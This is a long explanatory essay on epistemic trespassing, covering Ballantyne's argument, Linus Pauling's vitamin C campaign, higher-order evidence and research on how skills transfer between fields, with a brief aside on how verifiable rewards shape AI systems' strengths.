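# Epistemic trespassing and deference to experts outside their field

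## What epistemic trespassing is

Epistemic trespassing occurs when an expert passes judgment on a question in a field where they lack competence. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne gave the practice this name in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018). A year earlier, Tom Nichols had called it "cross-expertise poaching" in a book on expertise. Experts have to decide how sure to be when they leave the subject they know, and their listeners have to decide how much a reputation made in one subject is worth in another.

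### Linus Pauling and vitamin C

Both writers use the example of the American chemist Linus Pauling. He won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1954 and the Nobel Peace Prize in 1962, after years of campaigning against nuclear tests. He was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes without sharing either, according to the National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997). In *Vitamin Crusader* (1995), he recalled that when he later turned to vitamin C, he found several investigators in the medical literature who had reported that high doses gave some protection against colds, and medical authorities who denied that the vitamin did anything except prevent scurvy. He sided with the investigators and in 1970 published the bestseller *Vitamin C and the Common Cold*.

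Researchers ran more than two dozen new trials after the book came out. *Vitamin C for preventing and treating the common cold*, a 2013 Cochrane review by Hemilä and Chalker, pooled the placebo-controlled ones. In the general population, people who took the vitamin every day were only 3% less likely to catch a cold than people on placebo. Their colds were 8% shorter in adults and 14% shorter in children. Among 598 marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on subarctic exercises, the vitamin roughly halved the risk. Starting it after a cold had begun made no consistent difference. So Pauling was wrong that vitamin C prevents colds in most people, but partly right that it relieves them.

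The cancer claim fared worse. Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, reported in 1974 that large daily doses of vitamin C could make some patients' tumors regress. Two years later, he and Pauling compared 100 patients with advanced cancer who had taken the vitamin with 1,000 who had died over the years without it, and the treated patients seemed to have lived many times longer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Linus Pauling Stands By His Claim* (1985). But Cameron and Pauling had not randomly assigned patients to the two groups. If the treated patients' survival was counted from an earlier stage of their disease, they would have lived longer from that date even without the vitamin.

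Pauling knew the claim needed a better test. By his own account, he had asked the US National Cancer Institute for a randomized trial as early as 1973, and he kept asking until Charles Moertel of the Mayo Clinic agreed to run one. Moertel and his colleagues gave 150 patients with advanced cancer either ten grams of vitamin C a day or a placebo, and neither the patients nor the doctors knew who was getting which. *Failure of high-dose vitamin C (ascorbic acid) therapy to benefit patients* (1979) reported that median survival was about seven weeks and that the survival curves of the two groups were nearly identical.

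Pauling answered the next day in a press release, the Linus Pauling Institute's *Linus Pauling Rebuts New Mayo Study on Vitamin C* (1979). He objected that most of the Mayo patients had already had chemotherapy, which damages the immune defenses through which he believed the vitamin worked. This was a fair point, and he had made it before the trial, in an August 1978 letter to Moertel. But he also took the vitamin's failure in the trial as apparent confirmation that chemotherapy interferes with the treatment, and he kept describing the benefit to other patients as large, though no controlled trial had shown one.

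Moertel then ran the trial that Pauling had asked for, with 100 patients who had advanced bowel cancer and had received no chemotherapy. In *High-dose vitamin C versus placebo in the treatment of patients* (1985), the Mayo doctors reported that the vitamin neither slowed the disease nor lengthened survival, and that no patient with measurable disease improved. Pauling told the Associated Press that he had not read the paper and stood by his recommendation. Within days he accused the Mayo doctors of a "false and misleading claim", and he later called the article "fraudulent", according to Oregon State University's *The Years Alone*. In a letter that April, quoted by Evelleen Richards (1991), he warned the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* that further silence would implicate the editor in a "conspiracy to suppress the truth". Pauling did have a grievance, because Moertel had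 promised him a copy shortly before publication and reporters got theirs three days before he did.

Cameron gave vitamin C by vein as well as by mouth, as the introduction to the *Systematic Review of Intravenous Ascorbate in Cancer Clinical Trials* explains, but both Mayo trials used only oral doses. Healio's *High-dose IV vitamin C doubles pancreatic cancer survival* (2025) reports that in a randomized mid-stage (phase 2) trial, adding intravenous vitamin C to standard chemotherapy nearly doubled survival in advanced pancreatic cancer. If larger trials confirm this, vitamin C will have a use against at least one cancer, though in combination with chemotherapy, which Pauling thought would stop the vitamin from working.

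Being right would not clear Pauling of trespassing. In Ballantyne's view, a trespasser who arrives at the truth is lucky, because he did not get there by responding well to the evidence. Ballantyne also doubts that Pauling's crusade benefited anyone except the vitamin manufacturers, who helped to pay for it. That seems a little harsh, since the trials on colds that followed his book did find a small real effect.

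### Fields and experts

Ballantyne defines an epistemic trespasser as someone who is competent to judge well in one field but passes judgment in another where they lack that competence. Who counts as a trespasser therefore depends mostly on what "field" and "competent" mean.

Ballantyne treats a field as a set of questions. The set can be far narrower than a university department, so people can trespass without leaving their own discipline. Knowing how ascorbic acid reacts with other molecules, for example, does little to help anyone determine whether bowel-cancer patients who swallow ten grams of it a day live longer. The boundaries between fields can also blur. Biochemists and molecular biologists, for instance, study some of the same questions with different tools. Some questions, which Ballantyne calls hybridized, need evidence or skills from two or more fields, and an expert can trespass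 on them without noticing.

People also disagree about where one field ends and another begins. Reviewers complained that the philosopher Colin McGinn's book about disgust ignored the empirical research on it. McGinn replied that he was asking what disgust means for us as reflective beings, and that this was a matter for philosophy alone. If fields are sets of questions, he and his critics disagreed about which question the book was meant to answer.

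For Ballantyne, an expert in a field has both enough of the field's evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly and enough skill to weigh that evidence well. Joffrey Fuhrer, Cova and colleagues (2021), in *Pseudoexpertise*, describe an imaginary person who has memorized most of a subject but understands none of it. This person has plenty of information but is not an expert. Experts can also be wrong. Newton held many mistaken views, but he had the evidence and skill that the physics of his day required. Experts can disagree with each other or leave a question open, and part of knowing a field is knowing which of its questions are still open.

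Pauling probably lacked skill more than evidence. He had read the reports on colds, and he had gone to the National Cancer Institute with the case histories of Cameron's first 40 patients. A specialist in cancer trials would have been trained to distrust comparisons between treated patients and old records. Pauling had enough of that distrust to ask for a controlled trial, but he still recommended the vitamin in the meantime.

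Expertise in this sense is a competence, and neither it nor a title guarantees the other. In everyday speech, "expert" usually refers to someone's standing, such as their degrees, posts, prizes and invitations to speak. Some philosophers have argued that standing is part of what makes someone an expert, because nobody can serve as one without an audience that recognizes them. Fuhrer and colleagues accept that experts need recognition to do their job, but reject the extreme view that being an expert is nothing more than being recognized as one. On that view, an impostor with enough followers would be an expert. Pauling's chemistry prize was good evidence of his competence in chemistry, and it still gave him standing when he moved into medicine, where most of that competence didn't carry over.

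Ballantyne also objects to confident opinions, but he leaves experts free to investigate whatever they like. An expert can properly investigate a question before being competent to answer it. Pauling was investigating when he pressed for a randomized trial, and medicine benefited. But he was holding a confident opinion beyond his competence when he told the public to take large doses, both before anyone had run that trial and after two trials had gone against him.

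### Pseudoexperts, pundits and laypeople

People other than trespassers also speak on subjects they have not mastered. Fuhrer and colleagues define a pseudoexpert as someone who seeks public recognition as an expert in a field and behaves like one, but is unable or unwilling to give the reliable information people want from an expert, while others in the field would do it better. Their main example is Stéphane Bourgoin, for decades the French media's authority on serial killers, who falsely claimed to have trained with the FBI and interviewed 77 killers, and eventually confessed. Bourgoin had no real expertise in any field, whereas a trespasser is an expert in one field and need not pretend to be an expert in another. For example, when the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson calls philosophy useless, he does not pose as a philosopher.

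The two can overlap, and Pauling is a borderline case. Fuhrer and colleagues list him among the trespassers, but he also headed an institute of "Science and Medicine" that bore his name and wrote popular books of health advice, which looks much like seeking the standing of a medical authority. Unlike Bourgoin, Pauling invented no credentials and plainly believed what he said.

Pundits comment on too many subjects to be expert in all of them. A newspaper columnist might explain a bank failure on Monday and a border war on Thursday. He may sound very sure of himself, but he has no home field (one in which he has earned his standing as an expert) whose authority he could overstretch. He usually presents himself as a well-read generalist who sees what the specialists miss. Laypeople with opinions claim even less authority. A bus driver who tells his family that vitamin C cures colds may believe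 exactly what Pauling believed, on worse evidence, but he has no reputation as an expert to make the belief more credible. Ballantyne sets such people aside, and they raise the separate problem of non-experts who knowingly reject what experts tell them.

Real achievement in another field, then, sets the trespasser apart, and the complaint that such achievement makes people overconfident is at least as old as Plato. In the *Apology*, Socrates recounts questioning the politicians, poets and craftsmen most renowned in Athens for their skill. The craftsmen did know their crafts, but because each had succeeded at his own, he "thought himself very wise in most important pursuits", and Socrates judged that this error overshadowed the wisdom they had. Socrates did not need more skill than the people he questioned to expose their error. As Ballantyne points out, he could lead them to contradict themselves,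 and it takes no special knowledge to see that two statements cannot both be true.

### The listener's side

Most listeners cannot do even that much, because a speaker can be consistent and still be wrong. A novice is a listener who lacks the evidence and skill to judge a field's claims directly. Everyone is a novice in almost every field, so it is usually sensible to defer, which means accepting a judgment, or giving it great weight, because of who made it. Deference works well when a speaker's credibility, meaning how far listeners believe them, matches their competence. But listeners can also believe an incompetent speaker or ignore a competent one.

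Novices find it hard to judge whether someone is competent. Plato argued in the *Charmides* that only a real doctor could unmask a false one. Aristotle was more hopeful, since he thought anyone who wears a shoe can tell whether the shoemaker knows his trade. Fuhrer and colleagues, who compare these views, think that novices do have some clues, including the speaker's arguments, credentials, interests and past record and the agreement of other experts, and that fakes thrive where these clues are hardest to read. Croce and Marsili (2025), in *Misplaced Trust in Expertise*, argue that people who seek expert guidance can still end up trusting someone who has good credentials but is unreliable, and that they are less to blame the better the unreliability is hidden. A trespasser also has good credentials, but in a different field.

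In a checkable field, an agreed test can soon show whether an answer is right or wrong. Mathematics and computer programming are the clearest cases. Few laypeople can follow an advanced proof, but if a mathematician writes it in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can confirm that every step follows. A programmer can run code against a set of tests, though the tests may miss faults. Most personal, moral and political advice has no such check. Someone who asks whether to leave a marriage or support a tariff may wait years for the consequences, will never see how the other choice would have turned out, and may disagree with the next person about what a good outcome would be. This difference matters for AI because developers can build tests into training. The system attempts many problems, an automatic test marks the answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that passed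 more likely. Developers can supply these reward signals, called verifiable rewards, only where such a test exists. An AI system can therefore earn a strong public record in mathematics and code, then reply just as fluently to someone whose marriage is failing. That person has no way to test the reply and may trust it because of the system's record in mathematics and code.

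## Why experts should be less sure outside their field

Ballantyne's main argument is about what experts themselves should believe, though trespassing can also mislead listeners. He contrasts his view with that of the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who opened a 1944 book on biology by noting that people expect a scientist not to write about subjects he has not mastered, as a matter of "noblesse oblige". Schrödinger seems to have seen staying in one's own field as a kindness to others. Ballantyne thinks that trespassers also harm themselves, because they end up holding opinions with more confidence than is justified.

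He does not number his premises, but they come to this:

1. Many important questions are hybridized, so a reliable or responsible answer takes evidence or skills from two or more fields.
2. Most experts who answer such a question have mastered only one of those fields.
3. An expert who recognizes this about herself has reason to think that she did not reach her answer in a reliable or responsible way, and therefore has reason to be less confident in it.
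4. She could keep her confidence if she had good reason to think her case was an exception, but experts rarely do.

Ballantyne concludes that experts should often be far less sure of their answers to hybridized questions. He later made the argument a chapter of his book *Knowing Our Limits*. Fantl (2020), in a review of the same title, points out that several chapters share a pattern in which something casts doubt on our controversial beliefs and we usually have no good way to remove the doubt.

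### Questions that need more than one field

Ballantyne's main example is free will. From the 1950s to the 1980s, philosophers studied it with thought experiments. One philosopher would propose a principle about what makes an action free, and another would imagine a case where the principle gave the wrong answer. Then neuroscientists and psychologists claimed to have found unconscious precursors of choices that seem free. Ethicists connected freedom with blame and responsibility, and experimental philosophers began to study what sways people's judgments about the thought experiments. The question is still whether we are free, but a philosopher who knows only the thought experiments now has only part of the evidence.

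Other questions needed several fields from the start. To explain the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, researchers draw on paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. A question can also be hybridized when only one field is working on it, if a good answer would require others. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives an example from public health. Someone who can reliably assess claims about how viruses evolve will typically lack the competence to judge whether the benefits of lockdowns outweigh the costs, though a television interviewer may well ask her about both.

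Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, call this sort of trespassing commonplace in interdisciplinary research. Ballantyne suspects that university deans and grant agencies encourage it by funding such research. He gives no figures, so his view of how common it is rests on impression, though few large public questions seem to belong to a single field.

An expert can fall short on a hybridized question by lacking the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. A philosopher may be well trained in statistics but lack the evidence because she has never read the experiments on free will. Another may have read them all but lack the skills to tell a well-designed experiment from a bad one. A few months of reading may make up for missing evidence, but missing skills are harder to notice and take longer to acquire.

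### The principle

Suppose an expert in one field accepts a claim but recognizes that she lacks another field's evidence about it, or that field's skills for weighing the evidence. Under Ballantyne's principle, she then has reason to be less confident in the claim, unless she has reason to accept a defence. A defence is a set of facts showing that she violates no epistemic norm (no standard for forming beliefs well) by accepting the claim.

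The principle applies only to experts who recognize what they lack. It gives them a reason to lower their confidence but does not determine by how much. Even a true defence helps an expert only if she has reason to believe it. A biologist who dismisses theology without knowing anything about it might be right that it has nothing to teach him, but he would still have no defence for dismissing it.

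### Evidence about one's own reasoning

When a philosopher with an opinion about free will realizes that she knows no neuroscience, she learns something about how she reached that opinion, but nothing about whether people are free. Philosophers call evidence about how well someone formed a belief "higher-order evidence."

Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, uses a weather forecast to explain the difference between evidence about a question and evidence about one's own reasoning. If an updated forecast makes sun less likely tomorrow, I should lower my confidence in sun, but the update gives me no reason to think I reasoned badly before. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Legal Cross-Examination*, describe someone who reviews his own predictions and finds that he has forecast sun far too often. That discovery also gives him a reason to doubt that tomorrow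 will be sunny, although it has nothing to do with tomorrow's weather.

In a case of Christensen's, a junior doctor has diagnosed a patient and prescribed drugs when a nurse points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. Even if the diagnosis is correct, she should be less sure of it until she has rechecked her thinking, because she knows how often exhausted people make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* lists other reasons for such doubt: bias, drugs, lack of oxygen, and the discovery that an equally informed and thoughtful person disagrees. Ballantyne adds the discovery that one has trespassed. If anything, the trespasser has more reason for doubt than the tired doctor, because the doctor has the right training and is only short of sleep.

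Some philosophers deny that higher-order evidence can undermine a belief in this way. De Benedetto and Peruzzi report that these "level-splitters" want to judge evidence about the world separately from evidence about one's own reasoning. On their view, the doctor may keep believing her diagnosis if it really follows from the symptoms. This would be a serious objection to Ballantyne's principle if it were right, but it would not help most trespassers much. It lets someone keep a belief only when her evidence supports it, and someone who has seen half of the evidence, or cannot weigh it, is badly placed to know whether hers does.

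Ballantyne considers a different objection himself. He imagines a mechanic who knows two tests for an engine fault, one that takes five minutes and one that takes several hours. Both are fairly reliable but imperfect. If the quick test finds no fault, the mechanic can reasonably believe there is none without knowing what the slow test would show. Perhaps a philosopher can likewise rely on her own arguments without consulting the neuroscience.

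Ballantyne replies that the mechanic has good reason to think the quick test is enough. A philosopher who knows that "Are we free?" is a hybridized question has no such reason, because she knows that her own field can't reliably answer it alone.

This reply depends on how strictly one defines a hybridized question. Ballantyne usually means a question whose answer requires resources from several fields. At one point, though, he describes it as a question that experts in different fields could each try to answer with their own resources. The mechanic's question fits the looser description, since it can be answered in either of two ways. So an expert can accept that several fields study her question and still claim that her own is sufficient. She would then need a reason for thinking so, and being unable to see what the other field would add is a weak reason if she doesn't know that field.

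### Three defences

Trespassers can try to show that their case is an exception, and Ballantyne examines three ways of doing it.

A trespasser may defend herself by claiming that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne uses this defence against astrology. He admits that astrologers have evidence and skills that he lacks, but he does not think these let them reliably establish their claims. He would also allow the defence against a field that assumes a known scientific law is false. In another version, the trespasser claims that the other field's evidence could only help her. A philosopher who denies free will might think that neuroscience could be a problem only for people who believe in it.

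Ballantyne thinks this defence is rarely available, because dismissing a field properly takes a lot of knowledge. The trespasser can get that knowledge from people who know the field, or she can study the field until she is competent, but then she is no longer trespassing. The evidence in interdisciplinary debates also tends to be mixed, so it is unlikely to support only her side. And researchers are often too quick to dismiss work they don't do. Many philosophers have told Ballantyne that the Gettier problem, a famous puzzle in his subfield about the definition of knowledge, was a waste of time.

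A commenter on *on epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a review of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that even the astrology example persuades only people who already think astrology is worthless, and that someone could dismiss religion or critical theory in the same way. The reviewer answered that Ballantyne can rely on more than his own impression because physicists, astronomers and most of the educated public reject astrology, whereas religion and critical theory have many serious defenders. The defence therefore works best when most people already reject the field and so have little need of it.

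A trespasser may instead claim that her own field's evidence settles the matter. Ballantyne allows that this could happen but gives no example. A possible case is a geneticist who uses DNA to test whether a woman claiming to be a lost princess is related to the royal family. If the test shows that she isn't, the geneticist can reject her claim without weighing the letters and memories that historians have argued over.

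Ballantyne objects that if someone's evidence were conclusive, the debate would normally be over. An expert who thinks she can prove that free will is an illusion should wonder why so many informed people still argue about it. This is a good reason for suspicion, but debates can also continue because people are stubborn; some people still insist that the Earth is flat.

Fantl thinks Ballantyne expects too specific an answer to doubts of this kind. If someone shows you a clever proof that 2 = 1, you may fail to spot the step that divides by zero and still be right to reject the proof, because everything else you know counts against it. Fantl suggests that our total evidence may protect many controversial beliefs in the same way, including the beliefs that humans are causing climate change and that a lone gunman killed Kennedy. Ballantyne seems to accept this sort of reply to flat-earthers,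 but he doubts that our evidence is that strong in most of the disputes we care about.

Climate change, however, is a weak test of the argument about trespassing. A philosopher can be confident that humans are warming the climate because climate scientists are confident of it, and Ballantyne permits this kind of deference. An expert who contradicts the other field, or has never asked what its members think, cannot count their agreement as part of her total evidence.

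Ballantyne expects most trespassers to claim that their skills carry over. He cites the biologist Richard Dawkins, who does not see what expertise philosophers of religion could have that scientists like him would lack. But expertise requires knowledge as well as skills. Even if Dawkins reasons about God as well as any philosopher does, he also needs to know the arguments philosophers have already made and answered.

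Ballantyne also doubts that trespassers can tell whether their skills have carried over, since they have no record of success in the new field. If a classical pianist who has never studied jazz says he can play like Oscar Peterson, we would want to hear him do it before believing him. General habits of good thinking are not much help either. A beginner who tries to consider both sides of an issue, for example, may not know what the sides are. Ballantyne cites experiments in which people failed to apply what they had learned after researchers changed the setting or subject of a problem.

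The defence can succeed when two problems have the same underlying structure and the expert knows it. The LessWrong reviewer argues that this happens more often than Ballantyne allows, and that someone who understands statistics and experimental design needs only a little background knowledge to interpret some areas of medicine and most social science. Cameron and Pauling's cancer study partly supports him, since a statistician who had only worked on crop trials could have seen its weakness without knowing anything about cancer. But finding a fault in a study is easier than working out what is true, and the same statistician would not have known whether vitamin C acts differently when given intravenously.

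Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, take a similar middle position. They think trespassers have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but that this does not vindicate them. A trespasser also needs a sense of whom to take seriously in the other field and how cautious to be about disagreeing with them. People acquire this sense through long experience in a field, so trespassers almost always lack it. Ballantyne's list of three defences may also be incomplete, since Watson (2022), in *Epistemic neighbors*, describes a doctor who properly overrules a specialist without using any of them.

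### How far the argument reaches

If the argument works, it applies very widely. Ballantyne accepts this and suspects that we have to trespass to answer most important questions. But he holds that people who trust their eyes and memories are not trespassing on the field of philosophers who doubt such things, and that anyone may accept an answer on the word of the relevant experts. According to Fantl, Ballantyne insists that he is not arguing for skepticism, although he first conceived his book as a skeptical treatise. Still, a person who followed his advice would have few confident opinions of her own about free will, God or economic policy.

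The argument may apply to itself, because Ballantyne is a philosopher who relies on psychologists' research to show that skills seldom carry over. The LessWrong reviewer complains that he cites mainly decades-old studies from a field with well-known replication problems. In the book, Ballantyne gives six replies to the charge that his method defeats itself. Fantl reports that Ballantyne thinks it more plausible that at least one reply is right than that the charge is. A simpler answer is that he had help from a psychologist, David Dunning, whom he thanked for comments on the paper and with whom he wrote a popular article about trespassing.

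Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who decides who is a trespasser, and objects that Ballantyne has not shown that trespassing is bad for society on balance. The second objection is fair, because Ballantyne lists the harms and hardly considers what outsiders may contribute. But his principle doesn't depend on whether trespassing is bad for society. An author could be overconfident in a book that starts a useful line of research. The principle also doesn't need a judge, since experts apply it to themselves, though they may apply it badly, especially when they already have a low opinion of the other field.

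Ballantyne deliberately leaves open how much an expert's confidence should fall. The existence of evidence she has not seen is not, by itself, enough reason to lower it. Imagine a philosopher who is 80% sure that people lack free will and expects that reading the neuroscience will leave her either 95% or 20% sure. To be consistent, she must give the 95% outcome a chance of 0.8 and the 20% outcome a chance of 0.2, because 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. Her present confidence already allows for what she might read. The argument therefore has to rest on higher-order evidence, because the unread papers give her a reason to change her confidence only if they make her doubt that 80% was justified in the first place.

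The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes one way to quantify such doubts, which is to treat ourselves like measuring instruments and match our confidence to our expected reliability. De Benedetto and Peruzzi discuss a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her instrument readings support this answer to a degree of 99%, and her calculation is correct. Then she notices that, at her altitude, lack of oxygen may be impairing her thinking. She knows that pilots flying this high get such calculations right only half the time. On the measuring-instrument view, her confidence should drop to about 50%.

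Trespassers rarely have a figure like that. Researchers could in principle check how often chemists are right about medicine, but nobody can score philosophers and neuroscientists on free will while there is no agreed answer. So the size of the reduction is usually a guess. This leaves a gap in Ballantyne's case. His principle supports some reduction, but he recommends that trespassers often give up confident answers to hybridized questions. An expert who went from 95% sure to 90% sure would satisfy the principle and still be confident. To get the stronger conclusion, Ballantyne needs to show that trespassers are quite unreliable, not just less reliable than they think. His evidence for that comes mostly from the research on transferring skills.

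The principle also doesn't help experts who never notice that they are trespassing, and Ballantyne predicts that there will be many of them. He cites the Dunning–Kruger effect, a finding by Dunning and his fellow psychologist Justin Kruger that people who know little about a subject tend not to realize how little they know, because they would need the same knowledge to spot their own mistakes. The effect may therefore be strongest in the trespassers who most need to lower their confidence.

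An oblivious trespasser still lacks the evidence or skill to answer well, and Ballantyne can criticize her belief on that ground without using the principle. It would also be odd if experts could keep their confidence by deliberately not looking for other fields. Those fields are usually easy to notice. Pauling must have known that medicine was a separate field with its own experts, because they spent years telling him that he was wrong.

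### What a trespasser can do

The most thorough remedy is to become competent in the second field, though no one can become an expert on every question that interests them. When scientists began to claim that free will was an illusion, the philosopher Alfred Mele learned enough of the science to understand how it bore on the debate. Ballantyne admits that most philosophers and scientists interested in free will have not done the same. Universities can help. Doctoral students in the philosophy of physics, for example, have to take graduate courses in physics.

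An expert can also answer a narrower question. A philosopher might stop judging whether people are free and judge only whether freedom is possible in a world where earlier events determine everything that happens. Ballantyne points out that even this question, which looks purely philosophical, now involves experimental studies of people's intuitions and debates in the philosophy of science about what laws of nature are. A conditional claim is safer, such as "if the neuroscientists are right about how decisions begin, then we are not free". The philosopher can defend the step from the neuroscience to the conclusion and leave the neuroscience to others. However, a conditional claim does not tell the public whether we are free, which is usually what they want to know.

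Ballantyne's last suggestion is to work with someone from the other field. He compares this to an easement, the legal right to cross another person's land. If a neuroscientist tests a philosopher's answer and finds that it holds up, the philosopher has more reason to believe it, even if she can't follow the neuroscience. The Department of Social Relations at Harvard, where anthropologists, psychologists and sociologists worked together from 1946 until the early 1970s, was an attempt at this kind of collaboration on a large scale.

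The philosopher still has to pick the right neuroscientist. Her colleague may hold unusual views or disagree with others who are just as well qualified. Ballantyne acknowledges that the philosopher doesn't know enough about neuroscience to tell, so she has to choose whom to rely on much as any other novice would.

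## Whether skill carries from one field to another

Ballantyne's case that trespassers are unreliable rests mostly on research into transfer, which means applying what was learned in one setting to another. Psychologists have studied transfer for over a century and still disagree about how often it happens. Detterman (1993) argued that people hardly ever apply an old lesson to a new situation, though he admitted that this sounds astounding because human progress looks like a history of doing so. According to *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, others think transfer is everywhere if you know where to look.

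### Near and far transfer

Transfer is "near" when the new setting closely resembles the old one, as when a mechanic repairs an engine slightly different from those she trained on. It is "far" when the two look very different, as when a chess player uses what he knows about sacrificing pieces to run a business. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argued that researchers kept disagreeing because they were comparing unlike studies. A single study can test near transfer in one respect and far transfer in another, so they proposed classifying studies along nine dimensions.

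Three of these concern what a person carries over. The skill may be a fixed procedure or a general principle. The improvement may be in speed, in accuracy or in how the person approaches the problem. And someone may tell her which skill to use, or she may have to remember it and see for herself that it applies. The other six concern the setting. For someone who has taken a course in statistics, they might look like this:

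| What changes | Nearer | Farther |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | another statistics problem | a claim about history |
| Place | the same classroom | a kitchen table |
| Time | the same afternoon | ten years later |
| Purpose | another exam | deciding whether to take a drug |
| Company | working alone both times | working alone, then on a committee |
| Medium | written both times | written, then in conversation |

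Scientists who comment on another field usually apply their skills to a new subject and for a new purpose, often decades after training and without being told which skills to use. Barnett and Ceci thought it misguided to estimate a single size for far transfer, the use of skills in contexts very different from those in which they were learned. They found substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but researchers had not yet tested the conditions that mattered most for many of the key questions.

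### What the classic experiments found

In 1908 the psychologist Charles Judd had schoolboys throw darts at a target under water. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder repeated the experiment with BB guns. Light bends as it leaves the water, so a boy who aims at where the target appears to be will almost certainly miss. The experimenters explained refraction to some of the boys, told the others only to hit the target, and then changed the depth. Ballantyne reports that the boys who had heard the explanation needed fewer shots to hit the target again.

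This was fairly near transfer, since the boys used the same gun at the same tank a short time later. They also knew the new task still involved water, so they had good reason to think the principle applied.

People often miss the connection between two similar problems when nobody points it out. In 1980 Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak tested this with a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumor with rays. A ray strong enough to kill the tumor would also kill the healthy tissue in its path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. Only about one person in ten finds it unaided. Gick and Holyoak had people first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that arrive by different roads. Across these experiments and a follow-up in 1983, about three in ten readers of the story then solved the puzzle. When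 the experimenters hinted that the story might help, about three-quarters did.

Ballantyne cites this work as a failure of transfer but does not mention that most people could use the general's idea once they were given a hint that it was relevant. *Transfer*, a review for biology teachers, describes the same problem in classrooms, where students often don't realize that a concept they have learned applies to a new topic. This is a problem for trespassers, because only someone who knows both fields can give them such a hint.

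A study of five young street vendors in Brazil shows that a change of setting can affect performance even when the subject stays the same. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher and her colleagues posed as customers, and the children got 98% of the sums right. When the researchers later gave them similar problems on paper, they solved 74% of the word problems and 37% of the bare calculations. The researchers thought the methods taught in school were getting in the way. Ballantyne's claim that the children could not solve the school versions is too strong.

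Samuel Wineburg's 1991 study of historians comes closer to trespassing because it tested working experts. He gave eight historians and eight high-school seniors conflicting documents about the Battle of Lexington, the first fight of the American Revolution. Some of the historians specialized in American history. All the historians asked who had written each document and what the writer wanted, while the students judged the documents against their own experience. The Americanists did best, followed by the other historians and then the students. So historians outside their period kept only part of their advantage over laypeople. The study was tiny, though, and the historians had moved only to another part of their own discipline.

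Skills can also carry over to places where they don't belong. Researchers included this question among ordinary arithmetic problems: there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship, so how old is the captain? About three-quarters of the middle-school students gave a number. One fifth-grader who answered 36 explained that you add in problems like this, and that this one was easy. Psychologists call this "overzealous" transfer. The boy added correctly, and checking his sum would not have shown him that adding was the wrong thing to do. An expert who brings a favorite method to a new field can make the same mistake, but the method may be too technical for listeners to see that it doesn't fit.

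### Chess, music and memory training

The LessWrong reviewer's complaint about old psychology studies partly applies to these experiments, several of which were small. Later research on far transfer is much larger, and mostly tests whether practicing a demanding skill makes people better at thinking in general.

In 2016, Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled 24 studies of chess lessons for schoolchildren. Children who took the lessons scored about a third of a standard deviation higher, on average, on tests of mathematics, reading and reasoning. But hardly any of the studies gave the other children a different new activity, so the gain may have come from the novelty or the extra attention. John Jerrim and his colleagues then reported a randomized trial with about 4,000 pupils in 100 English primary schools. A year after the lessons ended, the pupils who had taken them were no better at mathematics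 than the others.

Music lessons and memory exercises have done about as little to improve unrelated skills. People who practice holding items in memory get better at similar memory tasks (near transfer) but barely better at reasoning (far transfer). In 2019 Sala, Gobet and others combined the existing meta-analyses of memory training, chess, music and video games. After they corrected for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results, the average far-transfer effect was zero.

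These results count against the idea that training in a hard discipline improves thinking in general. Ballantyne suspects that Neil deGrasse Tyson relies on something like this idea when he talks about philosophy. Tyson may think that science has taught him critical thinking and that philosophy requires nothing else. But the studies do not show that experts are helpless outside their fields. Testing the general ability of a child who has had 30 hours of chess lessons is quite different from asking a chemist with 40 years of research experience about vitamin C.

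### Evidence that ability carries over

People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. Charles Spearman's *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) reported this pattern in schoolchildren. In one of his groups, marks in classics and mathematics had a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Psychologists have since found positive correlations in almost every broad set of mental tests. A single general factor usually accounts for a little under half of the differences in people's scores.

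A prizewinning chemist is therefore likely to learn medicine faster than most people would. But that ability gives him no medical knowledge and little advantage over the cancer specialists he is contradicting, who have studied cancer and have also come through years of selection for academic ability.

Ability in two fields can be correlated even if training in one does not improve the other. Strong chess players score somewhat higher than weak ones on tests of reasoning, but chess lessons do not seem to improve children's reasoning. The likely explanation is that people who reason well find it easier to become good at chess. Similarly, a physicist may have succeeded because she was already clever, and physics may not have made her any better at judging economic policy.

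Some training does carry over, and statistics is the best example. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett had interviewers telephone students on a statistics course for what seemed to be a survey about sports. One question was why the player named baseball's best newcomer usually does worse in his second season. He probably had some luck as well as talent in his first season, and is unlikely to be as lucky again. On some of the questions, students called at the end of the course were more likely to recognize the role of chance than those called at the start. They applied the idea at home, to a subject outside the course, without knowing that anyone was testing their statistics.

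In 1988, Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett compared graduate students in psychology, medicine, law and chemistry. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved students' reasoning about statistics and about misleading comparisons in everyday problems. Law students improved at a kind of logical reasoning. Chemistry students did not improve at any kind of reasoning tested, probably because chemists can usually control their experiments tightly and so get less practice with the messy comparisons that psychologists and doctors deal with. This result fits Pauling's willingness to trust a comparison between treated patients and old records, though a study of students 60 years younger than he was can't show that his training was the cause.

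Whether skill carries over to another field depends partly on what the first field teaches. Chess lessons teach a lot about chess positions, which rarely come up elsewhere, while statistics teaches rules about samples and chance that apply to baseball, medicine and crop yields.

### Forecasts inside and outside a specialty

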